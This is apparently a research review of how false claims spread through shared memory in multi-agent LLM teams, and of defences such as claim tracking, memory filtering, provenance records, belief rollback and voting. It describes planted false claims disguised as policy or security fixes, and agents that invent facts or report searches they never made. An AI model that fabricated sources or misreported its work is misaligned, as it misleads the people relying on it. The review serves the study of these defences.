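People can't read every note that agents write in 2,000 sessions, so most proposed repairs leave the checking to software. The software can act before a statement enters shared memory, when an agent reads it, or after someone has found it to be false. Researchers have tested some of these repairs on teams of agents and others only on the memory service, and they planted the errors in all of these tests.

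### Checking claims before they spread

Xie and colleagues built a program that sits between the agents and inspects each message before the recipient gets it. It leaves the topology unchanged and works on single claims, since one message may contain nine true statements and a false one. It handles a message in these steps:

1. A language model splits the message into claims that can each be true or false on their own.
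2. A smaller model compares each claim with a record of claims that the program has already confirmed.
3. If a claim follows from the record, the program passes it on and adds it to the confirmed claims.
4. If a claim contradicts the record, the program returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite. After a set number of failed attempts, it deletes the claim and sends the rest.
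5. If the record neither supports nor contradicts a claim, the program follows one of three policies.

The low-intervention policy tags the claim as uncertain, passes it on, and keeps it out of the confirmed record. The strict policy looks for outside evidence and uses a language model to judge the claim. The balanced policy applies the strict check only to claims from influential agents, such as an orchestrator or a summariser, and tags the rest.

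Xie and colleagues compared these policies with three other defences. In self-reflection, each agent reviews its own message before sending it. A guardrail called AGrail checks each message as a whole and replaces an unsafe one with a placeholder. A routing guard checks only whether one agent is allowed to hand over to another. They ran each method 1,080 times across three frameworks, with false claims stated plainly, presented as company policy or disguised as an urgent security fix.

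| Method | Final product free of the claim | Free of the claim and usable | Tokens per usable product | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Routing guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Claim tracking, low-intervention | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim tracking, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim tracking, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

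AGrail and the routing guard kept the claim out of most products, but largely because the teams rarely finished anything usable. When a team loses a whole message or handoff, it also loses the correct information in it.

The averages combine two different situations. When the researchers presented the claim as policy or a security fix, claim tracking kept 86% to 93% of products clean, while self-reflection kept only 6% clean. Plainly stated claims are probably closer to honest mistakes, and few of them reached the final product even without a defence. Claim tracking made little difference to these in LangGraph, where about 7% reached the product without a defence and 4% to 8% with it. In MetaGPT, it reduced the share from about 21% to between 0% and 4%. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that claim tracking works against disguised attacks than that it works against ordinary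 errors.

The Lisbon date presents another difficulty because "Venue confirmed for 5 April" would be the first statement about the date, so nothing in the record would contradict it. The low-intervention policy would tag it as uncertain, which might lead the scheduler to open the letter. The strict policy would require a search for evidence, and the result would depend on whether the search included the letter and whether the model read it correctly. In the experiment, the researchers had built a knowledge base for this search, but many teams have nothing similar.

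If the program did confirm the wrong date, it would pass the summary because the summary agrees with the record. It would send a later correction to 4 May back for a rewrite because the correction contradicts the record.

How often this happens depends partly on the model that compares claims. Xie and colleagues tested several models on claims that people had labelled. The published percentages fit a set of 52 claims, 44 of which did not follow from the evidence. The small model they used by default wrongly passed one of the 44, but recognised only four of the eight that did follow. GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed nine of the 44. The program uses GPT-4o-mini to rule on uncertain claims, although it can then consult the knowledge base.

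The protection greatly increases token use. In a separate test, a run without any defence took about 7,400 tokens and 41 seconds. The low-intervention policy used roughly three times as many tokens, and the strict policy nearly eight times as many. The balanced policy's token use depended on the topology. It matched the low-intervention policy in AutoGen's mesh, which has no hub, but was about as high as the strict policy's in LangGraph's star, where the hub handles most of the traffic.

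Detection alone achieved little in the same test. When the researchers left the checks in place but switched off the blocking and rewriting, only 3.1% of products were free of the claim, compared with 2.2% without any defence. These runs still used about 35,000 tokens each. In the traced failures, teams also often detected a problem without removing the belief that had caused it.

### Cleaning an entry before storage

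Claim tracking looks for false statements, but an accurate entry can also mislead if it applies only to the person who wrote it. Yang and colleagues found that one user's instructions often spoiled another user's results, and then tested a filter for such entries. Before the agent stores an interaction, a language model rewrites it to keep the task, the facts and the steps of the solution, and to leave out personal preferences, special definitions and local ways of working. If the model can't separate the two safely, the agent stores nothing.

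The table shows the share of later runs that went wrong without and with the filter. MIMIC-III and eICU are the two hospital databases.

| Type of instruction | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a term means | 59% → 28% | 89% → 63% | 83% → 0% |
| How to process or present a result | 69% → 47% | 67% → 7% | 20% → 7% |
| How to do the work | 44% → 41% | 64% → 50% | 67% → 7% |
| All | 60% → 41% | 71% → 33% | 57% → 6% |

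The filter worked best on Slack because it cleaned conversations but left the hospital agent's stored code unchanged. In that code, an instruction to round a figure may be a single function call, which a better filter could perhaps find and delete. But a rule for counting patients can determine the order and structure of the whole query, so there may be no single line to delete.

The filter's success also depended on how heavily the agent relied on the stored code. Rounding and similar instructions almost disappeared with eICU but survived in nearly half the runs with MIMIC-III. Yang and colleagues attribute this to MIMIC-III's more complicated structure, which makes new queries harder to write and so encourages the agent to copy old ones. They suggest storing a cleaned description of the task and having the agent write new code each time. They didn't test this, and it would lose part of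 the benefit of keeping a memory.

These results measure agents' answers and actions, but they don't show whether the filter also removes useful information. The researchers chose later tasks that the agent could already do without the stored entry, so it would probably have succeeded even if such information had been lost.

The filter also does not target plain factual errors, so "Venue confirmed for 5 April" would remain. It might remove the lesson "This venue writes the month before the day" because that looks like a local rule of interpretation, but it would be just as likely to do so if the lesson were true.

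When a team knows the right answers to its past tasks, it can use a simpler filter and store only the solutions that match them. The hospital agent that Xiong and colleagues studied was right three times as often with this filter as when it stored everything. But the filter can't be used when a team needs an agent to find an answer it doesn't already have, such as the date of its workshop.

### A warning to the reader

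The simplest repair is to add a sentence to the agent's instructions, which requires no additional agent or message. In a further set of debates, Becker and colleagues told the agents that the extra information they received might be unreliable.

When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning clearly raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and question type, the exception being Llama 3.3 on factual questions. The gain reached 18 percentage points when the agents voted and 28 when the last speaker's answer counted. When only one agent had read it, the warning helped by 6 to 10 points on the commonsense puzzles and, for one model, on the ethical questions. On the other questions, the two agents without the passage usually outvoted the third anyway.

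A warning could also make agents reject true information. When the passage was true, or when there was no passage, accuracy under voting changed by between −6 and +3 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. These results are encouraging, but each comparison used only one run of about 100 to 150 questions, which could easily miss a real loss of a few points.

This drawback was probably small because an agent that distrusted the passage could still answer this kind of question from general knowledge. The Lisbon scheduler would instead have to open the letter or ask someone. If it could do neither, it would probably use the plan's date despite the warning.

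In the earlier model of a shared store, a warning lowers r, the probability that an agent adopts a stored error, but leaves the error in the store, where the next agent to join the project will still find it. If a single false entry remains forever and each agent drops the error with probability 0.4 per round, halving r from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the share of time an agent holds the error from 20% to 11%.

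Becker and colleagues also tried a verifier, an additional agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote. The verifier never raised accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on the ethical questions by 7 and 8 points for two of the three models. The researchers attribute this to timing, because the list arrived after the agents had stated their solutions. But the verifier changed up to a quarter of the final answers, so the agents evidently responded to it. More likely, its objections did not reliably identify false claims. It wrote one text per debate and could not look anything up.

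### Replacing a false entry

Once someone discovers an error, the correct statement has to replace it. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) describe MemClaw, a commercial memory service that several of them help develop. MemClaw records who wrote each entry, the entry's status and a link to any entry it replaces. When two entries contradict each other, MemClaw marks the newer one as current and the older one as outdated.

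In each of 200 trials, the researchers sent the service two different values for an invented fact, such as two regions for the same server, and checked whether the second had replaced the first. In the 90 trials where the service accepted both entries, the second value always replaced the first, usually within about six seconds. But overall, the service registered a contradiction in only 98 of the 200 trials.

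The main obstacle was another safeguard in MemClaw, which rejects new entries that closely resemble existing ones before it checks for contradictions. This filter rejected 206 of the 400 entries. Many were exact duplicates that the test program had generated, so the rate in normal use may be far lower. Still, a correction often resembles the mistake it corrects. "Venue confirmed for 4 May" differs from "Venue confirmed for 5 April" by two words, so a duplicate filter might discard the correction and keep the wrong date.

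The service also has to detect that the two entries contradict each other. It did so only when each entry named a subject, a property and a value, a structure that a free-text note in a project file lacks. The property also had to be one that the service treated as having one value at a time. In an earlier attempt, "deployment_region" wasn't one of these properties, so the service skipped the check without warning.

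The invented facts were neither true nor false, so the perfect score shows that newer entries replaced older ones, not that correct entries replaced wrong ones. If the letter had gone through two agents and the second had misread the date, the same rule would have replaced 4 May with 5 April.

The provenance records did better. The researchers built 50 chains of four entries, in which each entry named the one it was based on. They could trace every chain back to its first entry and found the right writer at each step, in about 0.3 seconds per step. When an agent has its own credentials, the service determines the writer's identity from the login, so the agent can't sign as someone else. This would have helped Philip Ward, whose agent found a note about a decision he had never made, because the record would have shown that an agent wrote the note. But writers supply the links to their evidence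 themselves, and the service can store a wrong link.

MemClaw can also restrict an entry to one group of agents, which would limit how many of them can adopt an error. Two tests of this feature gave conflicting results. In one, searches returned 72 of 164 entries that the searching agent wasn't entitled to see, while in the other, outside agents saw none of 80.

All of these are tests of the memory service. No agent used the entries to answer a question or do a task, so the results don't show whether better records lead to better decisions.

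### Removing what followed from the error

Replacing the date in the plan doesn't change the schedule and the summary, which still rely on the old date. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a way to find items that depend on replaced information. The system keeps observations in a log that agents can only add to. It stores conclusions separately, each with a list of the observations and earlier conclusions it rests on.

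If a conclusion p turns out to be false, the system deactivates

{p} ∪ {every conclusion that depends on p, directly or through others}.

Some of these conclusions may also have other support, so the system tries to derive each one again from the remaining valid evidence and restores those that pass. In the Lisbon example, it would withdraw "5 April" and "send invitations on 8 March". It could restore a conclusion such as "the venue has accepted the booking", because the letter supports it regardless of the date.

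He and Yu illustrate the problem with an agent that manages databases. A network fault makes the agent conclude that Database-3 has crashed, so it shuts the database down and sends all traffic to Database-1. An engineer restores Database-3 but doesn't correct the agent's memory, which still contains the crash, so the agent shuts the database down again.

He and Yu simulated five agents managing 100 small services and introduced false signs of a crash. When the researchers restored only the service, the agents made an average of 6.4 further mistakes per incident. When they also withdrew the false conclusion that the service had crashed, and what followed from it, the average fell to 0.15. The researchers recorded only one run, kept no measure of variation and state that the results are not experimental validation. The comparison is also weak because nobody told the agents in the first condition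 that the crash was a false alarm. A short message might have prevented many of the repeated mistakes.

The method depends on agents recording every dependency. He and Yu prove that no conclusion resting on the false one stays active without independent support, but the proof covers only recorded dependencies. If agents recorded each dependency 90% of the time, the system would reach the last of five conclusions in a chain after the false one with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the scheduler failed to record that it had used the plan, "8 March" would stay active after the rollback.

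Someone also has to identify the false conclusion before it can be withdrawn. The researchers knew which conclusion was false because they had planted it, but the tests of failure tracing suggest that models often can't find the step where an error began. Withdrawing a conclusion also can't undo actions already taken because of it, such as sending invitations to guests.

### What might have stopped real failures

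All of these tests start with an error that suits the repair. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* instead examines which controls could have stopped 95 naturally occurring failures. For each failed run, Claude, the annotating model, listed every kind of control that would have both detected the error and reached the part of the system the error affected. Claude also chose the most direct of these controls.

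| Control | Would have reached | Most direct in |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | 74% | 11 runs |
| Task contract fixed at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 runs |
| Rule for stopping when progress stalls | 40% | 14 runs |
| Provenance on stored facts | 38% | 20 runs |
| Human review | 33% | 0 runs |
| Tests with known results | 21% | 8 runs |
| Checkpoint and restore | 1% | 0 runs |

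These percentages are based on a model's judgements about what would have happened, and nobody reran the teams with the controls in place. The model had information that each run had failed and could list any number of controls. It listed 3.7 per run on average, which makes the individual percentages look high.

The figure for independent judges is especially easy to misread because it depends on a judge acting on the evidence against an error. It is close to the share of runs (72%) whose logs contained such evidence, and the researchers treat the two as the same finding. In most of those runs, an agent already had the evidence in its input and didn't act on it. Becker and colleagues' verifier is a reason to doubt that a judge would have done better.

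Provenance was the most direct control more often than any other, mainly because agents had invented facts. A rule that every stored claim must have a source would have rejected many of these. But an agent that reports a search it never made could also cite a source it never opened. The rule works best if the software records each tool call and attaches the actual result to the claim.

In the last row, checkpoints rarely count as a control that would have stopped an error, because they can't detect one. The study separately estimates that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs, but this assumes that someone already knows where the error began and restores the state just before it. In another 56 runs, even that would have failed, because the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, and the agent would have followed it again. In the remaining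 four, the error was in shared state, which restoring one agent doesn't change.

He and Yu's rollback could in principle help with some of the 56, because it withdraws a false assumption instead of returning to an earlier moment. But it could help only if the system had recorded the plan as a set of conclusions with their reasons.

Checking beliefs against the environment ranks only third in the table, but it has better experimental support. When Pitre and colleagues gave debating agents retrieval, the failure rate on one kind of question fell by half. In Zhou and colleagues' website tasks, agents that went back to the site recovered from most lost results. Neither experiment tested an agent that already held a false belief from shared memory.

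### Checkers that share the worker's mistakes

A judge's usefulness depends on what information it gets and how it reads it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites earlier research to argue that a verifier with the same information as the worker contributes little. Self-reflection is the extreme case, because the checker is the same model with the same evidence. In Xie and colleagues' LangGraph runs, 27% of plainly stated false claims reached the final product when agents reviewed their own messages, versus about 7% when they didn't.

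An example with invented numbers shows why the two kinds of sharing matter. Suppose one date in ten in a team's plans is wrong, and a checker approves 95% of the correct dates. If the checker sees only the plan and a summary of it, it will also approve 95% of the wrong dates, so one approved date in ten will still be wrong.

If the checker opens the letter but runs on the same model as the first agent, and so repeats a misreading 80% of the time, 8.6% of the dates it approves are wrong. If a different checker opens the letter and repeats the misreading only 10% of the time, 1.2% are wrong. If a different model reads only the plan, 10% are still wrong, however capable the model is.

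Using a model from another company may not be enough to get from 80% to 10%, since different models often choose the same wrong answer. For a date, a better check might be a short program that detects that 04/05 has two possible readings and sends the venue a query. None of the experiments here varied the checker's model and its evidence separately, so they can't show which matters more.

Software can detect some shared evidence without judging whether any claim is true. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a gate that checks whether agreeing sources are independent before letting a new belief spread. With complete links of the kind He and Yu describe, a program could count all statements that trace back to the same entry as one source. The Lisbon plan and the summary would then count once, and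 the checker would have no second source to justify "verified". The program would still count two agents as separate sources if each had opened the letter and misread it in the same way.

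## What this shows about reasoning split among many workers

A program that traces statements to their sources can compare only what agents have written down. When agents divide the reading among themselves, one of them may see a fact that would expose an error but leave it out of its report because it looks unremarkable. If this happens more often as the work is divided further, it is also a problem for factored cognition, which depends on workers who each see very little.

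### A contradiction that no worker sees

*Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on legal document review. Agents read the files on a business deal and wrote a report on anything alarming. In 11 of these tasks, the researchers planted 73 contradictions by changing a recurring figure in some folders but not others. A report counted as detecting a contradiction only if it flagged the disagreement and described the difference correctly.

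Three models each did every task twice under each of three arrangements, with the same budget. In the first, a single agent did everything. In the second, a lead agent could use workers and could also read the documents itself. In the third, the lead had to divide the documents among workers and could not open any itself. Each arrangement had 438 chances to detect a contradiction.

| | Single agent | Optional delegation | Required delegation |
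|---|---|---|---|
| The agents between them read both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Both figures reached the lead | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| The final report contained both figures | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| The final report flagged the contradiction | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

Teams that had to delegate found more of the evidence but detected slightly fewer contradictions. They lost most of the evidence when workers reported their findings. Workers had read both figures in 301 cases, but their reports contained both in only 106 (35.2%).

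Suppose one worker in the Lisbon project reads the venue's letter and reports the event date as 5 April. Another reads the caterer's contract, which says 4 May, but reports only that the caterer will serve sixty people and has received a deposit. The second report is accurate, and the worker had no indication that the date mattered. The lead receives only the first date, so it has no reason to ask about a second. A single agent reading both documents would at least have both dates in its context window.

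When a team splits its documents among more workers, more of the contradictions are between documents read by different workers. Twenty documents form 190 pairs. If four workers read five documents each, the same worker reads both documents in 40 of these pairs, and the other 150 are split between two workers. With ten workers reading two each, 180 pairs are split.

The lead can still notice such a contradiction if both figures appear in the reports. When different workers held the two figures, both appeared in the reports in 26.8% of cases, about what would happen if each worker passed on its own figure half the time. If a second layer of agents summarised those reports and kept both figures at the same rate, only 7% of the pairs would reach the lead. Nobody has measured this second step, so the 7% is only an illustration.

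Reading everything did not guarantee that an agent would notice a contradiction. The single agents had both figures in half of all cases but flagged the contradiction in only a sixth. The fall in detection from 16.2% to 13.2% is also small, at 13 contradictions out of 438, and chance could explain it. Detection fell by 5.5 percentage points for each of the two GPT models but rose by 2.1 for Claude Haiku 5.5. With optional delegation, GPT-5.6 Luna detected 7.5 points more than it did alone, although its workers reported both figures for just one contradiction in 146. The safer conclusion is that collecting much more evidence did not improve detection.

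Comparing the team with a single agent on the same contradictions better supports the explanation. When one worker had read both figures, the team flagged 34.2% of the contradictions and the single agent flagged 22.5%. When the figures were split between workers, the team flagged 10.0% and the single agent flagged 18.9%.

Zhang and colleagues also found that leads flagged 72.2% of contradictions when both figures came from one worker, but only 17.1% when they came from different workers. They conclude that the lead often fails to combine the evidence even when it has all of it. That may be true, but a worker that had read both figures could have noticed the contradiction and reported it, leaving the lead little to do but repeat it. The 17.1% is also based on only 35 cases.

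The third arrangement simultaneously forced the lead to delegate, gave each worker separate documents and prevented the lead from opening the sources. Optional delegation had the highest detection rate with all three models. Being unable to open a document may therefore do more harm than having many workers, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

When a worker omits a correct figure, contamination becomes harder to stop. The omission isn't itself contamination, because the worker hasn't adopted anything false. But a lead that receives only the altered figure will probably use it, and the only agent that saw the correct figure has already finished its work.

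### Larger teams and deeper splits

Several results suggest that contamination may grow with team size. In the earlier calculation for a shared store, doubling the number of agents doubled the rate at which someone had to remove false entries. Pitre and colleagues' larger teams were less likely to adopt a correct answer that only a minority held. Xie and colleagues attribute amplification to which agents read which others' output, regardless of how a particular prompt is worded. But none of these results comes from tracking the same false entry in a shared file through real teams of different sizes.

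A much larger comparison of team designs, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), seems to offer a direct measurement. It covers single agents and four kinds of team, tested in 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. In an independent team, agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. The paper reports an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones.

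These figures do not mean that the teams made 17 or 4 times as many errors. Kim and colleagues define two kinds of amplification. The task-level kind is a ratio of failure rates:

A_task = (share of tasks the team fails) / (share of tasks a single agent fails).

Single agents failed 53.4% of tasks on average, so a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often. The paper puts the actual ratios at about 1.1 to 1.3. Its average success rates imply a ratio of 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralised ones, so centralised teams failed about as often as single agents.

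The 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level amplification values, which the paper describes as the extra computation that coordination failures cause, estimated from the tokens in the logs. It is unclear what this measures. Independent teams have the highest amplification, even though their agents exchange no messages and so can't contaminate each other, and the paper's own classification of errors finds no coordination failures among them. The measure also had no significant effect on performance after controlling for the teams' other features.

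*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) compares these figures with a bound. If n workers do separate subtasks and each fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is at most n·p, or n times that of one worker. A hub that catches a share d of the errors lowers the bound to about n(1 − d) times. This reasonably explains why a checking orchestrator helps. But the regression in Kim and colleagues' paper covers teams of at most four agents, so an amplification of 17.2 would exceed the bound of 4 if it were a ratio of failure rates.

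On financial analysis, centralised teams succeeded in 63% of tasks and single agents in 35%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent, in relative terms. In financial analysis, one agent can study a company's filings while another reads the news about it, but in Minecraft each move depends on the result of the previous one. How strongly the parts of a task depend on each other seems to matter at least as much as the number of workers.

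The researchers also tried teams of up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while centralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from having more than five. They held the total token budget constant, so each agent in a larger team had fewer tokens. Performance could therefore fall even if no false statements spread.

*Factored cognition*, from the open research group EleutherAI, gives an early measurement of how depth affects accuracy. GPT-3 worked through nested arithmetic expressions in several steps, and its accuracy was 66% with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. When it had to give the answer directly, its accuracy was only 15%, 4% and 2%. Splitting the problem helped at every depth, but accuracy still fell as depth increased because every step had to be right. GPT-3 is a very old model, and a newer one would do much better on this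 arithmetic. Factored cognition still depends on whether checking can keep errors rare enough as the number of steps grows.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that it can. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

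The researchers made every move a separate subtask. An agent received the general strategy, the previous move and the current positions of the disks. It returned the next move and the resulting positions, which the software passed to the next agent. Each agent therefore relied completely on what the previous agent had written, and the chain was far longer than any in the contamination experiments.

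The model, GPT-4.1 mini, made a mistake on roughly one move in a thousand. At that rate, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. So the software asked for the same move several times and accepted an answer only when it had k more votes than any other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative (the worst case), the right move wins with probability

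1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance that the whole run succeeds. The table shows the result for p = 0.999.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically 0 |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Raising the winning move's required lead by one vote makes a wrong move about a thousand times rarer, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and the system solved the puzzle without an error. Errors therefore don't have to accumulate just because a task has many steps. The vote stopped them before they entered the state that the next agent read.

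The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. If the model prefers a wrong move 60% of the time at one particular step, the right move wins only 23% of the time when a lead of three votes is required, and less than 2% of the time when a lead of ten is required. A single step like this would probably ruin the run, and requiring a larger lead would make that more likely.

In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, the model never made a mistake on the same step in two separate runs. But in the full run, one step took 18 rounds of voting to decide. The software discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning. This reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

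An agent that sees only the current positions also can't discover that an earlier agent got them wrong. *LEAD* (2026) tests the same kind of isolation on the Tower of Hanoi and another puzzle, and aims to break the "no-recovery bottleneck" named in its title.

The puzzle made voting unusually easy. The researchers supplied the strategy, and the rules determined what counted as a step. All the next agent needed to know about the work so far was the positions of 20 disks. A program could count the votes because any two correct answers were identical. The researchers could also measure the error rate in advance because they knew the right move for any position. No agent had to decide which findings to pass on, or explain a new concept to an agent that had never seen it.

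The Lisbon team had none of these advantages. If ten agents read "Venue confirmed for 5 April" in the plan and vote on when to send the invitations, all ten will probably choose 8 March. Reopening the letter before the vote would help only if most of them read the date correctly.

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution, or following a known strategy, from insight, or finding one. They tested execution, and they say it is not yet known which important problems can't be divided so finely. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, agents also voted on how to divide the problem, and the researchers call the results promising. But multiplication has an exact answer, and people worked out how to divide it long ago.

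### People working in relay

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) describes Ought's test of a harder kind of division, with people as the workers. In autumn 2018, 103 programmers worked on mathematical programming problems that would have taken one of them 20 to 90 minutes alone. Each programmer had ten minutes, then handed a shared notes document and the code to someone who hadn't seen the earlier work. They started 40 problems and solved four.

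This result was less bad than it sounds. The players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and 15 of the 40 chains had no more than five people. Many chains may have ended because no more players were available. The players also had little practice at dividing problems, and the experiment didn't rigorously compare them with people working alone. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in relay. On one problem, players built quickly on each other's work and got the right answer.

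The longest chain is a human example of an error that persists in shared memory. Forty-one players worked on a problem about numbers whose neighbouring digits differ by one. They made substantial progress, but one line of the code handled the first digit incorrectly, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. The website would have marked their answer wrong, but ten minutes was too short to understand the program and find the faulty line.

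One player later recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading them. Work went better when an earlier player had left a task that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug, by contrast, often required understanding both the problem and the program. This suggests that writing a program is easier to divide among people than correcting it.

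Ought later had people judge arguments by checking individual steps. The participants identified some invalid arguments by finding an implausible step, but the method was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. They also disagreed a great deal about which steps were valid. That would be a problem for a vote like the one in the Tower of Hanoi, which needs most voters to be right at every step.

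Critics of factored cognition have argued since 2022 that anyone who has worked in a company should expect such results, because dividing a problem well requires someone who understands how the parts affect each other, and such people are scarce. In their example, a business owner who needs a contract knows what the business needs and a lawyer knows the law, but an owner with legal training will usually write a better contract than the two together. Companies have had strong reasons to solve this problem for centuries, yet it is still common.

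The critics also describe how errors could spread through a tree of well-meaning workers. A worker far down the tree might come to believe something false and alarming, and answer that the person at the top urgently needs to know it. The workers above choose which answers to pass on, and they are more likely to pass on a persuasive one, whether or not it is true. In a very large tree, the most persuasive of many such errors might reach the top.

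Supporters reply that human organisations are a poor model for copies of one person or machine. Many economic theories attribute the inefficiency of organisations to people's differing interests, and copies whose only goal is to answer the question would have less reason to compete for credit or hide mistakes. The copies could also use the same tested procedure throughout the tree, whereas a company has to train each new employee. Some supporters had expected the relay to go badly because ten minutes is too short to explain a difficult problem, and they were more hopeful about thirty minutes.

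The critics answer that start-ups with about twenty employees who broadly share a goal still have many coordination problems. They think much of the difficulty is finding out what others know and need, which remains hard even when everyone means well. The agent experiments support this point. The workers in Zhang and colleagues' study had no evident reason to hide figures from the lead, but they still left many out. The experiments don't test the supporters' claim about procedures, because the workers had no carefully developed procedure for reporting.

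### An engineering fault or a limit of decomposition

One reason to see these failures as engineering faults is that today's shared memory is crude. Most of the failures described so far involved a missing part that engineers know how to build. The Lisbon plan had no link to the letter, and the lead in the document review couldn't open the files. Designers of computers with several processors sharing one memory needed precise rules for when one processor's changes become visible to the others. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) points out that agent memory has no formal equivalent of these rules.

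Some theory from parallel computing already seems to apply to agent teams. Mieczkowski and colleagues tested Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a job can get when only part of it can run in parallel. If half the job has to be done in sequence, even unlimited workers can at most double the speed. As the law predicts, teams of up to five agents gained most on tasks with independent parts and almost nothing on highly sequential ones. This result is about speed rather than accuracy, but it suggests that engineers can use some existing theory when they design agent teams.

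On this view, the document review failed because of a bad report format. Each worker could list every date, sum and count with its source, and a program could compare the lists. These would be much shorter than the documents. Agents, preferably running different models, could vote on doubtful readings, and the lead could open the source whenever two entries disagreed. The Tower of Hanoi result shows that unreliable workers can get far when the system catches errors at every step.

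All these repairs are compatible with the argument that decomposition has a limit. A list of figures works because somebody knew beforehand that the contradictions would be between figures. In general, a worker has to decide what to leave out before it has seen what the others found. If it leaves out too much, the lead can't see the connection, but if it leaves out nothing, the lead has to read everything and dividing the reading saves very little. Better software doesn't remove this choice, and stronger models can only predict more accurately what will matter.

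Rules for computer memory also do not address whether a stored value is true or whether two differently worded sentences conflict. The paper on computer architecture itself describes agent memory as the harder problem, because agents store many kinds of material and rarely state which items depend on which.

The argument is strongest for concepts like those in Ought's textbook example. If all the workers rely on the same slightly wrong definition, a vote among them won't correct it. A provenance record can lead a reader back to the definition, but it doesn't show that the definition is wrong. Noticing the mistake may require the slow learning that dividing the problem was meant to avoid.

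The evidence so far favours the engineering explanation for errors that fit in one checkable sentence, such as a date, a file location or a test result. Most errors that researchers have planted or traced are roughly of this kind. Agents with access to the right information often rejected them, and retrieval and source checks often helped. There is hardly any evidence either way for errors about concepts. Each explanation may be right about a different kind of error. If so, a team with excellent records could still share a basic misunderstanding.

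Several experiments could help separate these explanations. One would start from Zhang and colleagues' suggestion to give every team the same evidence and vary only which agents receive it. Researchers could divide the documents among one, two, four or eight workers, let the lead open sources, and require the workers' reports to list facts. If eight workers then detect as many contradictions as one reader, and their reports stay short, the earlier loss was an engineering fault. If detection recovers only when the reports grow almost as long as the documents, the limit is real for that kind of task.

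A second experiment would plant either a wrong figure or a slightly wrong definition and give the workers the same means of checking both. If the engineering explanation is right, sources, voting and retraction should eventually control both errors. The other explanation would gain support if these methods controlled only the figure, and if agents that had worked through the original examples rejected the definition far more often than agents that had read only a summary. The researchers would have to count the agents that adopt an error separately from those that only mention it.

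Depth needs a separate test that keeps the documents and number of workers the same but puts one, two or three layers of summaries between the workers and the lead. The results would support the engineers if better reporting rules keep the loss near zero at every layer, and their critics if the loss returns whenever the important connection is of a kind the rules did not anticipate.

All these tests compare a team with a single reader, so the material has to fit into one context window. People use large teams mainly for jobs that don't fit. Longer context windows will let researchers test larger jobs this way, but people will probably give teams larger jobs too.
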